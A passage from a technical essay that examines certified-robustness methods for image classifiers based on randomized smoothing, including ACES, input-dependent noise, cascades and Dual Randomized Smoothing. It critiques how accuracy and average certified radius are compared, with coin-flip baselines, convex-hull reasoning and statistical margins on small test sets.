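Suppose σ = 0.5, and for some picture the lower confidence bound is 0.90 for the selector and 0.99 for the certification network's class. The selector's radius is then 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 and the classifier's is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, so ACES returns 0.64. After an alteration of size 0.9 the certification network would still give the same answer, but the selector might pass the picture to the core network. (The core network may well agree. The rule just can't count on it.)

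Leaving out the selector's radius could considerably inflate the certified accuracy shown in a plot. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, ACES has a certified accuracy of 23.0% at radius 1.5. Counting only the classifier's radius for the selected pictures could raise this to as much as 34.6%, the certification network's certified accuracy on the whole test set.

### The best noise level for each picture

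Smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 are different classifiers, even if they share a base classifier. Choosing σ for each picture can therefore fail in the same way as choosing between networks.

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) searches for the σ that gives each picture the largest radius, starting from the σ used in training and moving it step by step in the direction that increases the radius. But the formula for the radius compares noisy copies of the original picture with noisy copies of the altered one, and it assumes the same σ for both. Suppose the search settles on σ = 0.5 for a picture, where "cat" wins with a radius of 1.0. For an altered copy at distance 0.6, the search starts again and may settle on σ = 0.25, where "dog" wins. The radius of 1.0 is correct for the classifier with σ fixed at 0.5, but not for the system that chooses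 σ for each picture.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this and add a memory that keeps certified regions with different classes from overlapping. The system stores every picture it has processed, along with its class and certified region. If a new picture falls inside a stored region that has a different class, the system returns the stored class and shrinks the new region to fit inside the stored one. If the new picture lies outside such a region but its own region overlaps it, the system shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap.

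This makes the certificates consistent, but the answers depend on the order in which pictures arrive. If an altered copy comes first and gets the wrong class, an original in the stored region gets that class too. Sun and colleagues describe a similar method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into balls, gives each ball one noise level and stores the balls at test time. They object that storing them prevents the system from processing pictures in parallel.

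In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different classes, so the memory never changed a result. This is weak evidence that the memory is unnecessary, because different photographs are mostly much further apart than the certified radii. The conflicts that matter are between a photograph and its altered copies, which an ordinary test set doesn't contain.

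For Gaussian-trained networks on CIFAR-10, the best reported certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises from 40.1% to 47.8%, and the ACR from 0.591 to 0.784. The second ACR is hard to reconcile with the certified accuracies printed next to it. Even if each accuracy held until the next listed radius, the area under the curve would be only about 0.71. The rest would have to come from the 0.5% of images certified at radius 2.5, whose radii would have to average well over ten.

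Such radii are possible in principle. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* points out that if one class dominates at high noise, the radius grows without limit as σ increases, so nothing makes the search stop. It is unclear whether this happened in the experiments.

### Why σ can't simply vary a little

The same paper proves limits on repairing the proof by letting σ change only slightly between a picture and its altered copy. Sun and colleagues summarise these limits by saying that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma can't allow a reasonably flexible σ.

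A small change in σ can reverse the base classifier's vote, because the length of the noise depends on σ. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.50 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.52 the length is about 28.8, so the two ranges of length hardly overlap. A base classifier that returns "cat" when the noise is shorter than 28.3 and "dog" when it is longer would give "cat" about 95% of the votes at σ = 0.50 and 8% at σ = 0.52 on the same picture. No real network is likely to behave like this, but the standard proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except its vote share, so it has to cover this one too.

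### A cascade over noise levels

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses a few fixed noise levels and tries them from highest to lowest. The cascade stops at the first level where one class has more than a set share of the votes, and abstains if no level qualifies. Here that share is one half, the value at which the paper's formula for the radius works.

This resembles the cascades that Mangal and colleagues broke, but the radius takes account of the levels that the cascade passed over. Say the cascade stops at level k with class A. Its radius is the smallest of these numbers:

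- the usual radius σₖΦ⁻¹(p_A) at level k
- for each higher level j and each class B other than A, the distance σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B), where p_B is an upper bound on B's vote share at level j

The second kind of number is how far an attacker must move the picture before B could win a majority at the higher level and stop the cascade there. Suppose "cat" has at most 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0 and "dog" at most 35%, so the cascade moves on. At σ = 0.5, "cat" has at least 95%, which gives a radius of 0.82. At σ = 1.0, "dog" could reach a majority after an alteration of 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.65) = 0.39. The certified radius is the smaller number, 0.39, which comes from σ = 1.0 even though the picture was classified at σ = 0.5.

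Jeong and Shin also fine-tune the denoising diffusion model, because a confident error at one noise level stops the cascade with the wrong class. In the example they highlight, the two changes together raise clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

Sun and colleagues object that the cascade stops at the highest noise level where a class has a majority of the votes, which often isn't the level with the largest radius. For example, a class with 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0 has a radius of 0.25. If the same class has 99% at σ = 0.5, the radius would be 1.16 there, but the cascade has already stopped at σ = 1.0.

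### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Dual Randomized Smoothing, the system of Sun and colleagues mentioned earlier, removes the memory and certifies the choice of σ instead. Its theorem requires σ to be constant only within the certified region. Suppose the system chooses the same σ for every input within a distance R_σ of a picture, and the classifier with that σ fixed has a certified radius R_c. The whole system then returns the same class for every alteration smaller than

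$$R_{\text{final}} = \min(R_\sigma,\, R_c)$$

The argument is the same as for ACES. Within R_σ the system is identical to a classifier with fixed noise, and within R_c that classifier's answer doesn't change. The system's behaviour further away doesn't affect the certificate. The Neyman–Pearson limit doesn't apply because σ doesn't vary within the region, so any valid certificate for the fixed-noise classifier would work, including the original one. Sun and colleagues instead say that they get around the limit by using a different proof, based on how fast the vote can change as the picture moves.

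A second smoothed network, the variance estimator, chooses σ from a short list, which in most experiments is 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each noise level is a class for the estimator, so CERTIFY can compute a radius for its choice as it does for any other classifier. The estimator's own noise must be at least as high as the highest level on the list, or the largest radius it can certify would limit the final radius.

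To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certified each training picture at every listed level, using 100 noisy copies each time, and recorded the radii. The training labels give each level a weight that increases with its radius, instead of marking only the best level, because some wrong choices reduce the radius more than others. If the radii at the three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice loses 1.6, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it loses only 0.1. A further term in the loss rewards the estimator for making the same choice on different noisy copies, which raises R_σ.

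At test time, the system runs CERTIFY on the estimator and then on the classifier at the chosen σ, each with half of the permitted error probability. Splitting the error probability reduces the certified radius only slightly. With σ = 1.0, 100,000 copies and an estimated p_A of 0.99, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

The extra network makes certification slower. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies takes 22.58 seconds on average, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The cascade of Jeong and Shin takes 20.21 seconds on average, but 42.21 if it has to try all three levels. Training on ImageNet also takes a lot of computation, since finding the best noise levels for the training pictures took 128 graphics cards about 42 hours each.

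### The gains in absolute terms

Sun and colleagues report that their dual system improves on the accuracy of Jeong and Shin's cascade on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first improvement is 6.1 points, from 39.15% to 45.27%, and the second is 5.7 points. The third must be between 2.5 and 4.5 points, judging by the cascade's accuracies at the neighbouring radii. At radius 0, however, the dual system is 6.0 points worse.

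The next table compares the systems on CIFAR-10. The ACR values are again estimates from the areas under the published curves. "Ready-made" systems use an existing denoiser and classifier. For the fine-tuned versions, Sun and colleagues adapted the classifier, and Jeong and Shin adapted the denoiser.

| System | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.25 | at 2.0 | ACR (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
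| Single σ = 0.25, ready-made | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | – | – | 0.49 |
| Single σ = 0.5, ready-made | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | – | 0.61 |
| Single σ = 1.0, ready-made | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% | 0.46 |
| Dual, three levels, ready-made | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 12.73% | 3.54% | 0.54 |
| Dual, σ = 0.25 and 0.5, ready-made | 78.37% | 48.42% | 35.61% | 18.41% | – | 0.60 |
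| Cascade, three levels, fine-tuned | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 5.31% | 0.58 |
| Dual, three levels, fine-tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% | 0.64 |

With ready-made parts and three levels, the dual system is not on the frontier, because the single classifier at σ = 0.5 is more accurate and has a larger estimated ACR. A certificate can be valid without being good. The weak point is probably the estimator, which has to choose a level from images with noise of σ = 1.0 and whose radius limits the classifier's.

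Dropping the highest level lets the estimator work at σ = 0.5, and the results improve at every listed radius up to 1.5. This version has nearly the same estimated ACR as the single classifier at σ = 0.5, with 4.9 points more accuracy. It is also better than the fine-tuned cascade on both measures, although a difference of 0.02 between two estimates is weak evidence. However, it can't certify any radius above 1.6. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, to the original three makes the system worse at every listed radius, perhaps because the estimator then chooses a level less consistently.

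Fine-tuning gives the three-level dual system the largest estimated ACR in the table. It is unclear how much of that is due to choosing σ for each picture, because the comparison doesn't include a single-noise classifier with the same fine-tuning.

On ImageNet, the reported gains over the cascade are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5:

| System | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
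|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single σ = 0.5, ready-made | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | – |
| Single σ = 1.0, ready-made | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The gains are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points. At radius 2.0 the cascade leads by 8.2 points. The single classifier at σ = 0.5 beats the dual system at every listed radius the single classifier can certify, but it can't certify radius 2.0, where the dual system still certifies 17.0% of the pictures. Up to that radius, the area under the dual system's curve is about 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the cascade. But both systems can certify radii up to 3.2, so the cascade's lead at 2.0 could give it the larger ACR overall.

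## Can a single model be compared fairly with the frontier of a combined system?

On a plot with NAC on the horizontal axis and ACR on the vertical axis, a smoothed network used alone is a single point and a combined system is a curve. The distance from the point to the curve can be measured as a horizontal gap, which is the difference in NAC at the same ACR, or as a vertical gap, which is the difference in ACR at the same NAC.

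Horváth and colleagues state their main ImageNet result using both gaps. They write that ACES has 15.8 points more NAC than a single network at the same ACR, or 0.14 more ACR at the same NAC. The single network is the Consistency-trained ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, with a NAC of 57.0% and an ACR of 0.806. The curve is for ACES with a certification network at σ = 1.0 and an EfficientNet-B7 core network.

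Their table of results, in steps of 0.1 in θ, is enough to reproduce both numbers. At θ = 0.4, ACES has a NAC of 72.8% and an ACR of 0.800, so its NAC is 15.8 points higher than the single network's at almost the same ACR. At θ = 0.6, it has a NAC of 57.8% and an ACR of 0.941. Linear interpolation between θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.7 gives an ACR of about 0.946 at the single network's NAC of 57.0%, which is 0.14 higher than the single network's ACR.

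The gaps depend heavily on the choice of single network. For the network at σ = 0.25 (63.6% natural accuracy, 0.512 ACR), measured the same way, the gaps are about 18.5 points in natural accuracy and 0.39 in ACR. For the network at σ = 1.0 (45.6%, 1.023), there is no horizontal gap because the ACES curve ends at an ACR of 0.997.

### The same average from different radii

The single network and the ACES curve have different noise levels. The next table shows how this affects the certified accuracies behind the two gaps.

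| | Single network, σ = 0.5 | ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.4 | ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | 57.0% | 72.8% | 57.8% |
| ACR | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.941 |
| Certified at 0.5 | 48.8% | 31.0% | 36.8% |
| at 1.0 | 42.2% | 28.2% | 32.6% |
| at 1.5 | 34.8% | 23.8% | 27.6% |
| at 2.0 | – | 20.2% | 23.6% |
| at 3.0 | – | 14.0% | 15.8% |

At θ = 0.4, ACES has nearly the same ACR as the single network, but its certified accuracy is 17.8 points lower at radius 0.5 and 14.0 points lower at radius 1.0. It makes up the difference at radii that the single network can't certify. By the area calculation, about 0.25 of its ACR of 0.800 comes from radii above 2.0.

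For someone who expects perturbations of up to 1.0, the 15.8-point gain in natural accuracy at the same ACR comes with a 14-point loss in certified accuracy. That may well be a good trade, but the plot doesn't show the loss.

At θ = 0.6, ACES dominates the single network but certifies 12 percentage points fewer images at radius 0.5. The gap is larger for the network at σ = 0.25. ACES at σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.2 dominates that network by a wide margin, with a NAC of 81.8% and an ACR of 0.559, but it certifies 22.2% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 54.0% for the network.

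Replacing the ACR with certified accuracy at one radius doesn't help if the radius suits only one of the systems. Horváth and colleagues point out that their most accurate Consistency network, the one at σ = 0.25, certifies nothing at radius 2.0, while ACES with a slightly higher NAC of 66.8% certifies 22.6%. But a radius of 2.0 is far above the maximum that can be certified at σ = 0.25. At radius 0.5, the single network certifies 54.0%, compared with 34.0% for ACES.

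### A better core network

The single networks in this comparison are all ResNet-50s, and the core network is an EfficientNet-B7. Core answers add nothing to the ACR, so replacing the core network moves every point of the ACES curve left or right without changing its height. Some of the 15.8 points must therefore come from the system's better core network.

Horváth and colleagues also tried a ResNet-50 as the core network. They report that ACES still has a higher ACR than the single networks, especially at high natural accuracies, and that EfficientNet-B7 widens the lead. They plot the ResNet-50 curve but don't list its values, so we can only estimate them roughly. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.4% for EfficientNet-B7. At θ = 0.4 the core network classifies nearly half of the pictures, mostly hard ones, on which the two cores probably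 differ most. Using ResNet-50 could therefore lower NAC by up to about seven points, which would leave a horizontal gap of around nine points.

Using the better core isn't obviously unfair, because one advantage of a combined system is that it can include any accurate network, even one too large to run on 100,000 noisy copies of each input. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) recommends using a more accurate standard network in a related design, which mixes the outputs of a standard network and a robust one instead of choosing between them. The more accurate network allows a larger weight on the robust network at the same clean accuracy, which indirectly improves the mixture's certified robustness.

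In ACES too, the core network contributes to the vertical gap, because a better core allows a higher θ, and therefore a larger ACR, at a given NAC. A user gets the whole benefit, but a researcher who wants to evaluate the selection rule has to compare systems with the same core.

The ready-made denoiser system that Sun and colleagues ran at σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 74.4% at radius 0 on ImageNet and an ACR of about 0.88, estimated from the area under its curve. It has only one noise level and no selector, yet it beats ACES at θ = 0.4 on both measures. This comparison is no fairer than the first, because the denoiser system is much larger and ACES could use it as a certification network. But it suggests that network size can matter more than how a system combines its networks.

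### Correct answers without a certificate

The single network at σ = 0.5 has a NAC of 57.0% and a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 55.4%, so nearly all of its correct answers have a positive certified radius. ACES at θ = 0.4 classifies 72.8% of the pictures correctly. When used on every picture, its certification network certifies the correct class for only 43.2% of them, and the selector can't increase that share. So at least 29 of the 72.8 percentage points are correct answers from the core network with a certified radius of zero.

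An attacker can usually overturn a correct answer that has no guarantee with a tiny change to the picture. Such an answer is still better than a wrong one if attacks are rare and the user sees the radius with each answer. But if the attacker chooses which pictures to submit, the accuracy these answers add may be worth very little.

*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) plots certified accuracy against radius for a mixed classifier and a smoothed one set to the same clean accuracy. An empty circle at radius 0 marks where a curve drops abruptly from the clean accuracy to the share of images with a real certificate. For ACES at θ = 0.4, the curve would drop from 72.4% to between 31% and 43%, which the ACR does not show.

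### One curve against three points

Horváth and colleagues evaluated ACES at more than 100 thresholds and compared it with three single networks. They chose the networks' training settings mostly for a large ACR. Nobody had tuned the networks for the highest natural accuracy at a given ACR, which is what the horizontal gap compares.

Other training methods provide better points. In the ImageNet results that Sun and colleagues collected for their critique of ACR, a SmoothMix network at σ = 0.5 has an ACR of 0.846 and a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 54.6%. Its NAC is probably one or two points higher than that. At an ACR of 0.846, the ACES curve has a NAC of about 69%, so the horizontal gap shrinks from 15.8 points to about 13. (ACES could use a better-trained certification network too, so the comparison needs the same training method on both sides.)

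However, some of the difference in the number of points is a real advantage for ACES. Horváth and colleagues argue that one would have to train a very large number of networks to cover the trade-off as finely as a single ACES system does. Users can also change θ after training.

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* tunes both the mixing weight and the noise level to get the best certified accuracy at each radius while keeping clean accuracy constant. The resulting frontier reaches much larger radii than a single smoothed network. But different points on it can belong to different settings, and a user has to pick one. For single networks, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. Either practice is reasonable as long as both sides of a comparison are treated the same way.

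### The cost of an answer

The ACES procedure published by Horváth and colleagues draws one set of noisy copies for the selector and another for the certification network, so as written it needs twice as many passes as a single smoothed network. With the entropy rule, both tests use the outputs of the same network, so they can share the copies, and the only extra work is one pass through the core network. A selector with its own network doesn't allow this saving.

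The dual system of Sun and colleagues takes about 60% longer to certify a picture than ordinary smoothing. A single classifier would take the same amount of time if it used 16,000 copies instead of 10,000. Its largest possible radius, by the formula, would then rise from 3.20σ to 3.33σ, and its confidence bounds would become slightly tighter. These changes are small compared with the effects of σ and the core network.

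### Tossing a coin instead of selecting

None of the comparisons so far separates the selector's contribution from that of the two networks. A suitable baseline would use the same two networks but choose between them regardless of the image. The published tables contain everything needed to calculate its results.

Suppose a coin sends each picture either to the core network (83.4%, 0) or to the certification network at σ = 1.0 (45.0%, 0.997). If the second has probability q, the expected values are

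$$\mathrm{NAC} = 83.4 - 38.4\,q, \qquad \mathrm{ACR} = 0.997\,q$$

An ACR of 0.800 requires q = 0.802, which gives an NAC of 52.6%. The certified accuracy at each radius is then 0.802 times that of the certification network.

| σ = 1.0 | NAC | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, q = 0.802 | 52.6% | 0.800 | 31.8% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| ACES, θ = 0.4 | 72.8% | 0.800 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 23.8% | 20.2% |

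The two systems have the same components and almost the same certified accuracy at every listed radius, but ACES is right on 20.2 points more of the unaltered pictures. That is strong evidence that the entropy rule does real work. (A coin needs no statistical test for its choice, so it could use the certification network at the ordinary confidence level, with 45.6% and 1.023. This raises the coin's NAC to 53.8%.)

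The coin is sometimes harder to beat. On CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues list ACES results for a MACER-trained certification network at σ = 1.0 (NAC 44.0%, ACR 0.796) and a core network with 99.0% accuracy. The last column below gives the NAC of a coin with the same ACR as each ACES result.

| θ | ACR | NAC of ACES | NAC of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.522 | 67.0% | 62.9% |
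| 0.7 | 0.618 | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.715 | 45.6% | 49.6% |

From θ = 0.7 onward, choosing at random gives a better point than the entropy rule, probably because of the selector's own radius. ACES returns the smaller of the selector's radius and the chosen network's radius, while random choice leaves the network's radius unchanged. At θ = 0.8, the selector sends 98.2% of the pictures to the certification network, so nearly all the core network's accuracy is lost, but the selector's radius is at least 2.0 for only 46.2% of those pictures.

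The coin gets this advantage because its choice carries no guarantee. As with a toss between two smoothed networks, its certificates hold only after the coin has landed. If the system tosses again for every picture, an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the core network answers. If the toss were computed from the pixels, identical pictures would get the same result, but changing one pixel could change that result, and the certificates would be false for the same reason as in cascades. Tossing the coin once, before any pictures arrive, would make the certificates valid, but the user would then have just one of the two networks, and the ACR of 0.800 would be an average over possible tosses rather than the ACR of that network. The coin is useful as a baseline for judging selectors, but it is not a suitable replacement for ACES in deployment.

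### The convex hull

Choosing between two classifiers by flipping a weighted coin can achieve any point on the straight line between them. For a given set of classifiers, the outer boundary of the points achievable this way is the edge of the set's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the classifiers' points.

Similar reasoning is common for classifiers that only have to answer yes or no. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot shows the share of positive cases that a classifier recognises, the true positive rate, against the share of negative cases that it wrongly reports, the false positive rate. Changing a threshold on the classifier's output traces a curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, consider users who don't know in advance how common the positive cases will be or how much each kind of mistake will cost. For any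 particular frequencies and costs, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm} \times \text{share of negatives}}{\text{cost of a miss} \times \text{share of positives}}$$

In one of their examples, there are five negative cases for every positive one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5. A line with that slope, moved in from the top left, touches the best classifier first. It never touches a classifier inside the hull first, whatever the slope, so such a classifier is not the best choice for any class frequencies and error severities. This test is stricter than Pareto dominance, since a point that no single classifier dominates can still be inside the hull.

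None of the three Consistency networks on ImageNet dominates another, but the network at σ = 0.25 lies inside the hull once the core network is added. A random mixture that uses the network at σ = 0.5 with probability 0.75 and the core network otherwise has a NAC of 63.6%, the same as the network at σ = 0.25, and a higher ACR (0.604 against 0.512).

Suppose a user is willing to give up w points of NAC for one unit of ACR. Of these four networks, the core is best if w is below about 33, the network at σ = 0.5 is best from there to about 53, and the network at σ = 1.0 is best above that. The network at σ = 0.25 is not best for any w, so the user could discard it if the analogy with ROC plots were complete.

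But the network at σ = 0.25 certifies 54.0% of the pictures at radius 0.5, while the coin certifies 36.6%, so a user who expects attacks of that size has good reason to prefer the network, even though it lies inside the hull. Under the assumptions of Provost and Fawcett, a classifier's expected cost is determined by its two rates and the known frequencies and costs. NAC and ACR don't determine the value of a certified classifier in this way, except to someone who values every unit of radius equally. The hull therefore shows which combinations of NAC and ACR random choice can achieve, but a classifier inside it may still be useful.

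### A coin that beats a trained network

The constant classifier from the argument against ACR shows this limit. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 10, it has a certified radius of 38.1 on every image and classifies 10% of them correctly, so its ACR is 3.81. Suppose a system chooses this classifier at random with probability 0.35 and otherwise uses an ordinary network with 95% accuracy and no robustness guarantees. Its expected NAC is 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 95% = 65.3%, and its expected ACR is 0.35 × 3.81 = 1.33.

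At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has an ACR of 0.757 and a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 62.3%. Its NAC may be a point or two higher, but the coin with probability 0.35 would still dominate it. The coin with probability 0.2 certainly dominates it, since it has a NAC of 78% and an ACR of 0.76. At radius 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 50.5% of the pictures, while the coin with probability 0.35 certifies 3.5%, all from the one class that the constant classifier returns.

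A larger σ makes the coin look even better. At σ = 1,000 and a probability of 0.01, it has a NAC of 94% and an ACR of 3.8. Even with radii capped at 55, the greatest distance between two CIFAR-10 images, it has a NAC of 83% and an ACR of 0.77 with a constant classifier at σ = 15 and a probability of 0.14.

Without a limit on σ, the plane has no meaningful frontier. Mixing a constant classifier with an accurate network also hides the constant classifier's low accuracy, which would be obvious if it were evaluated alone. No published system is known to do this on purpose, but any rule that sends a few images to a network with very high noise benefits from the same effect to some degree.

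### What to hold fixed

A comparison that measures what a selector adds should use the system's own certification network as the single model, with the same training and σ. Both sides also need the same test images, number of noisy copies and total error probability. If the comparison is between two combined systems, they should also share the same core network. With these fixed, θ can vary, and the results should include certified accuracy at radii that both sides can certify.

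Horváth and colleagues' tables allow this comparison at σ = 0.5. The last row uses a coin flip to choose between the core network and the single network, with the probability set so that the resulting NAC equals that of ACES at θ = 0.3.

| σ = 0.5 | NAC | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 57.0% | 0.806 | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.8% |
| ACES, θ = 0.5 | 59.2% | 0.795 | 48.2% | 41.8% | 34.4% |
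| ACES, θ = 0.4 | 62.4% | 0.777 | 47.6% | 40.2% | 33.4% |
| ACES, θ = 0.3 | 68.8% | 0.744 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| Coin | 68.8% | 0.446 | 27.0% | 23.3% | 19.2% |

At equal noise, ACES doesn't dominate the single network at any threshold because its ACR never exceeds 0.800, so there is no horizontal gap to report. But at θ = 0.3 it gains 11.8 points of NAC and loses between 2.0 and 4.4 points of certified accuracy at the listed radii. Similarly, at σ = 1.0, ACES with θ = 0.6 gains 12.2 points of NAC over the single network and loses at most 2.8 points of certified accuracy at any listed radius from 0.5 to 3.5. These results are less striking than a gain of 15.8 points at equal ACR, but they are easier to act on because a user can see how much certified accuracy is lost at each radius. The coin loses far more certified accuracy for the same NAC. At radius 1.0, its certified accuracy is 16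 points lower than that of ACES with the same two networks.

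## How large must a gap be before it counts?

If someone repeated the whole experiment, a point on the plot would move. CERTIFY would draw different noisy copies, the researchers might pick different test pictures, and training would produce a different network. The 99.9% confidence that papers quote covers only the variation from the noisy copies, not from the choice of pictures or the training run.

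The random draw of noisy copies affects the ACR least. With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, repeating CERTIFY typically changes a picture's radius by about 0.006, and these changes nearly cancel in an average over hundreds of pictures. A single false certificate among 500 pictures could add at most 0.004 to the ACR.

### Five hundred pictures

Horváth and colleagues evaluated ACES on 500 images per dataset. Their certification network for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 has a NAC of 57.2%. The standard error of a share p among n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.3 points. Another random draw of 500 images could easily have given 54% or 60%.

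The margin for the ACR depends on how widely the radii vary, which takes the mean squared radius as well as the mean. The certified accuracies are enough to estimate it:

$$\text{mean squared radius} = \int_0^\infty 2r\,\mathrm{CA}(r)\,dr$$

Linear interpolation between the listed values gives a mean square radius of 0.94 up to radius 1.5. About 0.12 of the ACR of 0.800 comes from beyond that, at radii around 1.7, which adds 0.41 to the mean square. The total is then 1.35, so the variance is 1.35 − 0.64 = 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.84. Dividing the standard deviation by √500 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.07.

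On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the margins at σ = 0.5 shrink to about one point of accuracy and 0.015 of ACR. The ACR margin is still five times the 0.003 lead that Sun and colleagues' recipe had over CAT-RS.

The choice of test images has reversed a published ranking. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) retested the released MACER networks and got lower figures than Zhai and colleagues. They traced the difference to the MACER code, which by default used 500 consecutive test images instead of all 10,000.

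| CIFAR-10 | ACR in Zhai and colleagues | ACR in Jeong and Shin (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| MACER, σ = 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.544 |
| MACER, σ = 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.691 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | 0.709 | 0.717 |

MACER leads at both noise levels in one column but trails at both in the other. The SmoothAdv networks are probably the same, since both papers used the released network with the best ACR. MACER's drops of 0.025 and 0.035 are within the margins of error for 500 pictures, about 0.03 and 0.06, so chance alone could explain them.

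Harder images would normally lower both methods' scores, but SmoothAdv's went up while MACER's went down. Perhaps the two methods' original scores came from different images.

The rows of the new table may not all use the same number of pictures either. In three of them, all 28 non-zero certified accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, as they must be with 500 pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the chance of this would be about 1 in 270 million.

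### The same pictures for both systems

When two systems classify the same pictures, an unusually hard set lowers both results, and much of the error cancels in the difference. To benefit from this, one has to compare the systems picture by picture. For accuracy, only the pictures that exactly one of the two gets right matter. If there are b pictures that only the first system gets right and c that only the second does, the difference is (b − c)/n, with standard error

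$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Two neighbouring ACES thresholds show how much this helps. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, NAC falls from 62.4% at θ = 0.4 to 59.2% at θ = 0.5. If the two figures came from separate sets of pictures, the margin on their difference would be 6.0 points, and a drop of 3.2 points would not be statistically significant. But only about 33 pictures switch networks between these thresholds, so b + c is at most 33. The margin is then at most 2.2 points, so the drop is significant.

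For ACR, the same method subtracts each picture's counted radius under one system from its counted radius under the other, then calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

ACES has a published lead of 15.8 points of NAC, or 0.14 of ACR, over the single ImageNet network at σ = 0.5. This lead is harder to judge because the tables give only averages, so the radii can't be compared image by image. Without that pairing, the margin of error on the ACR difference is also about 0.14, partly because the radii at σ = 1.0 vary so much. Pairing should reduce the margin, because images that are easy for one network tend to be easy for another. If the two sets of radii had a correlation of 0.7, the margin would fall to about 0.09, and the lead would be clear.

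The 15.8-point gap in natural accuracy is well above the unpaired margin for two accuracies, which is 5.8 points. However, the gap depends on where the ACES curve reaches the single network's average certified radius (ACR), and in that region an error of 0.07 in ACR changes the gap by about seven points.

### A band around a curve

Resampling the test pictures deals with both errors at once. It requires a record, for every picture and threshold, of whether each system's answer is right and what radius it counts for. Each resample consists of 500 pictures drawn at random from the original 500, with replacement, and gives a complete curve for each system and a gap between the two curves. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

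Each draw has to keep all of an image's results together, because resampling separately for each threshold or system would lose the pairing. The procedure takes very little computation because it needs no further passes through a network.

One can draw a band around a curve by taking the ACR at a fixed NAC from every resampled curve, marking the middle 95% of those values, and repeating this along the NAC axis. This band is valid at any single NAC chosen in advance, but the true curve will fall outside it at some NAC more than 5% of the time. A band for the whole curve has to be wider. One way to construct it is to widen the first band until 95% of the resampled curves lie entirely inside.

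More pictures would also narrow the margin, but halving it takes four times as many. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that certifying 500 ImageNet pictures with 100,000 copies each took 962 minutes. At that rate, reducing the ACR margin at σ = 0.5 from 0.07 to 0.02 would take about 6,800 pictures and nine days. For comparing two systems, it may be better to use 10,000 copies per picture and ten times as many pictures, although using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that can be certified and so reduces both ACRs.

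### Picking the winner on the test pictures

Suppose ten systems have the same true NAC of 57.2%, and each is tested on its own sample of 500 pictures. Someone who reports only the best of the ten results will overstate the true NAC by 3.4 points on average, through luck alone. With a hundred systems, the excess is about 5.5 points.

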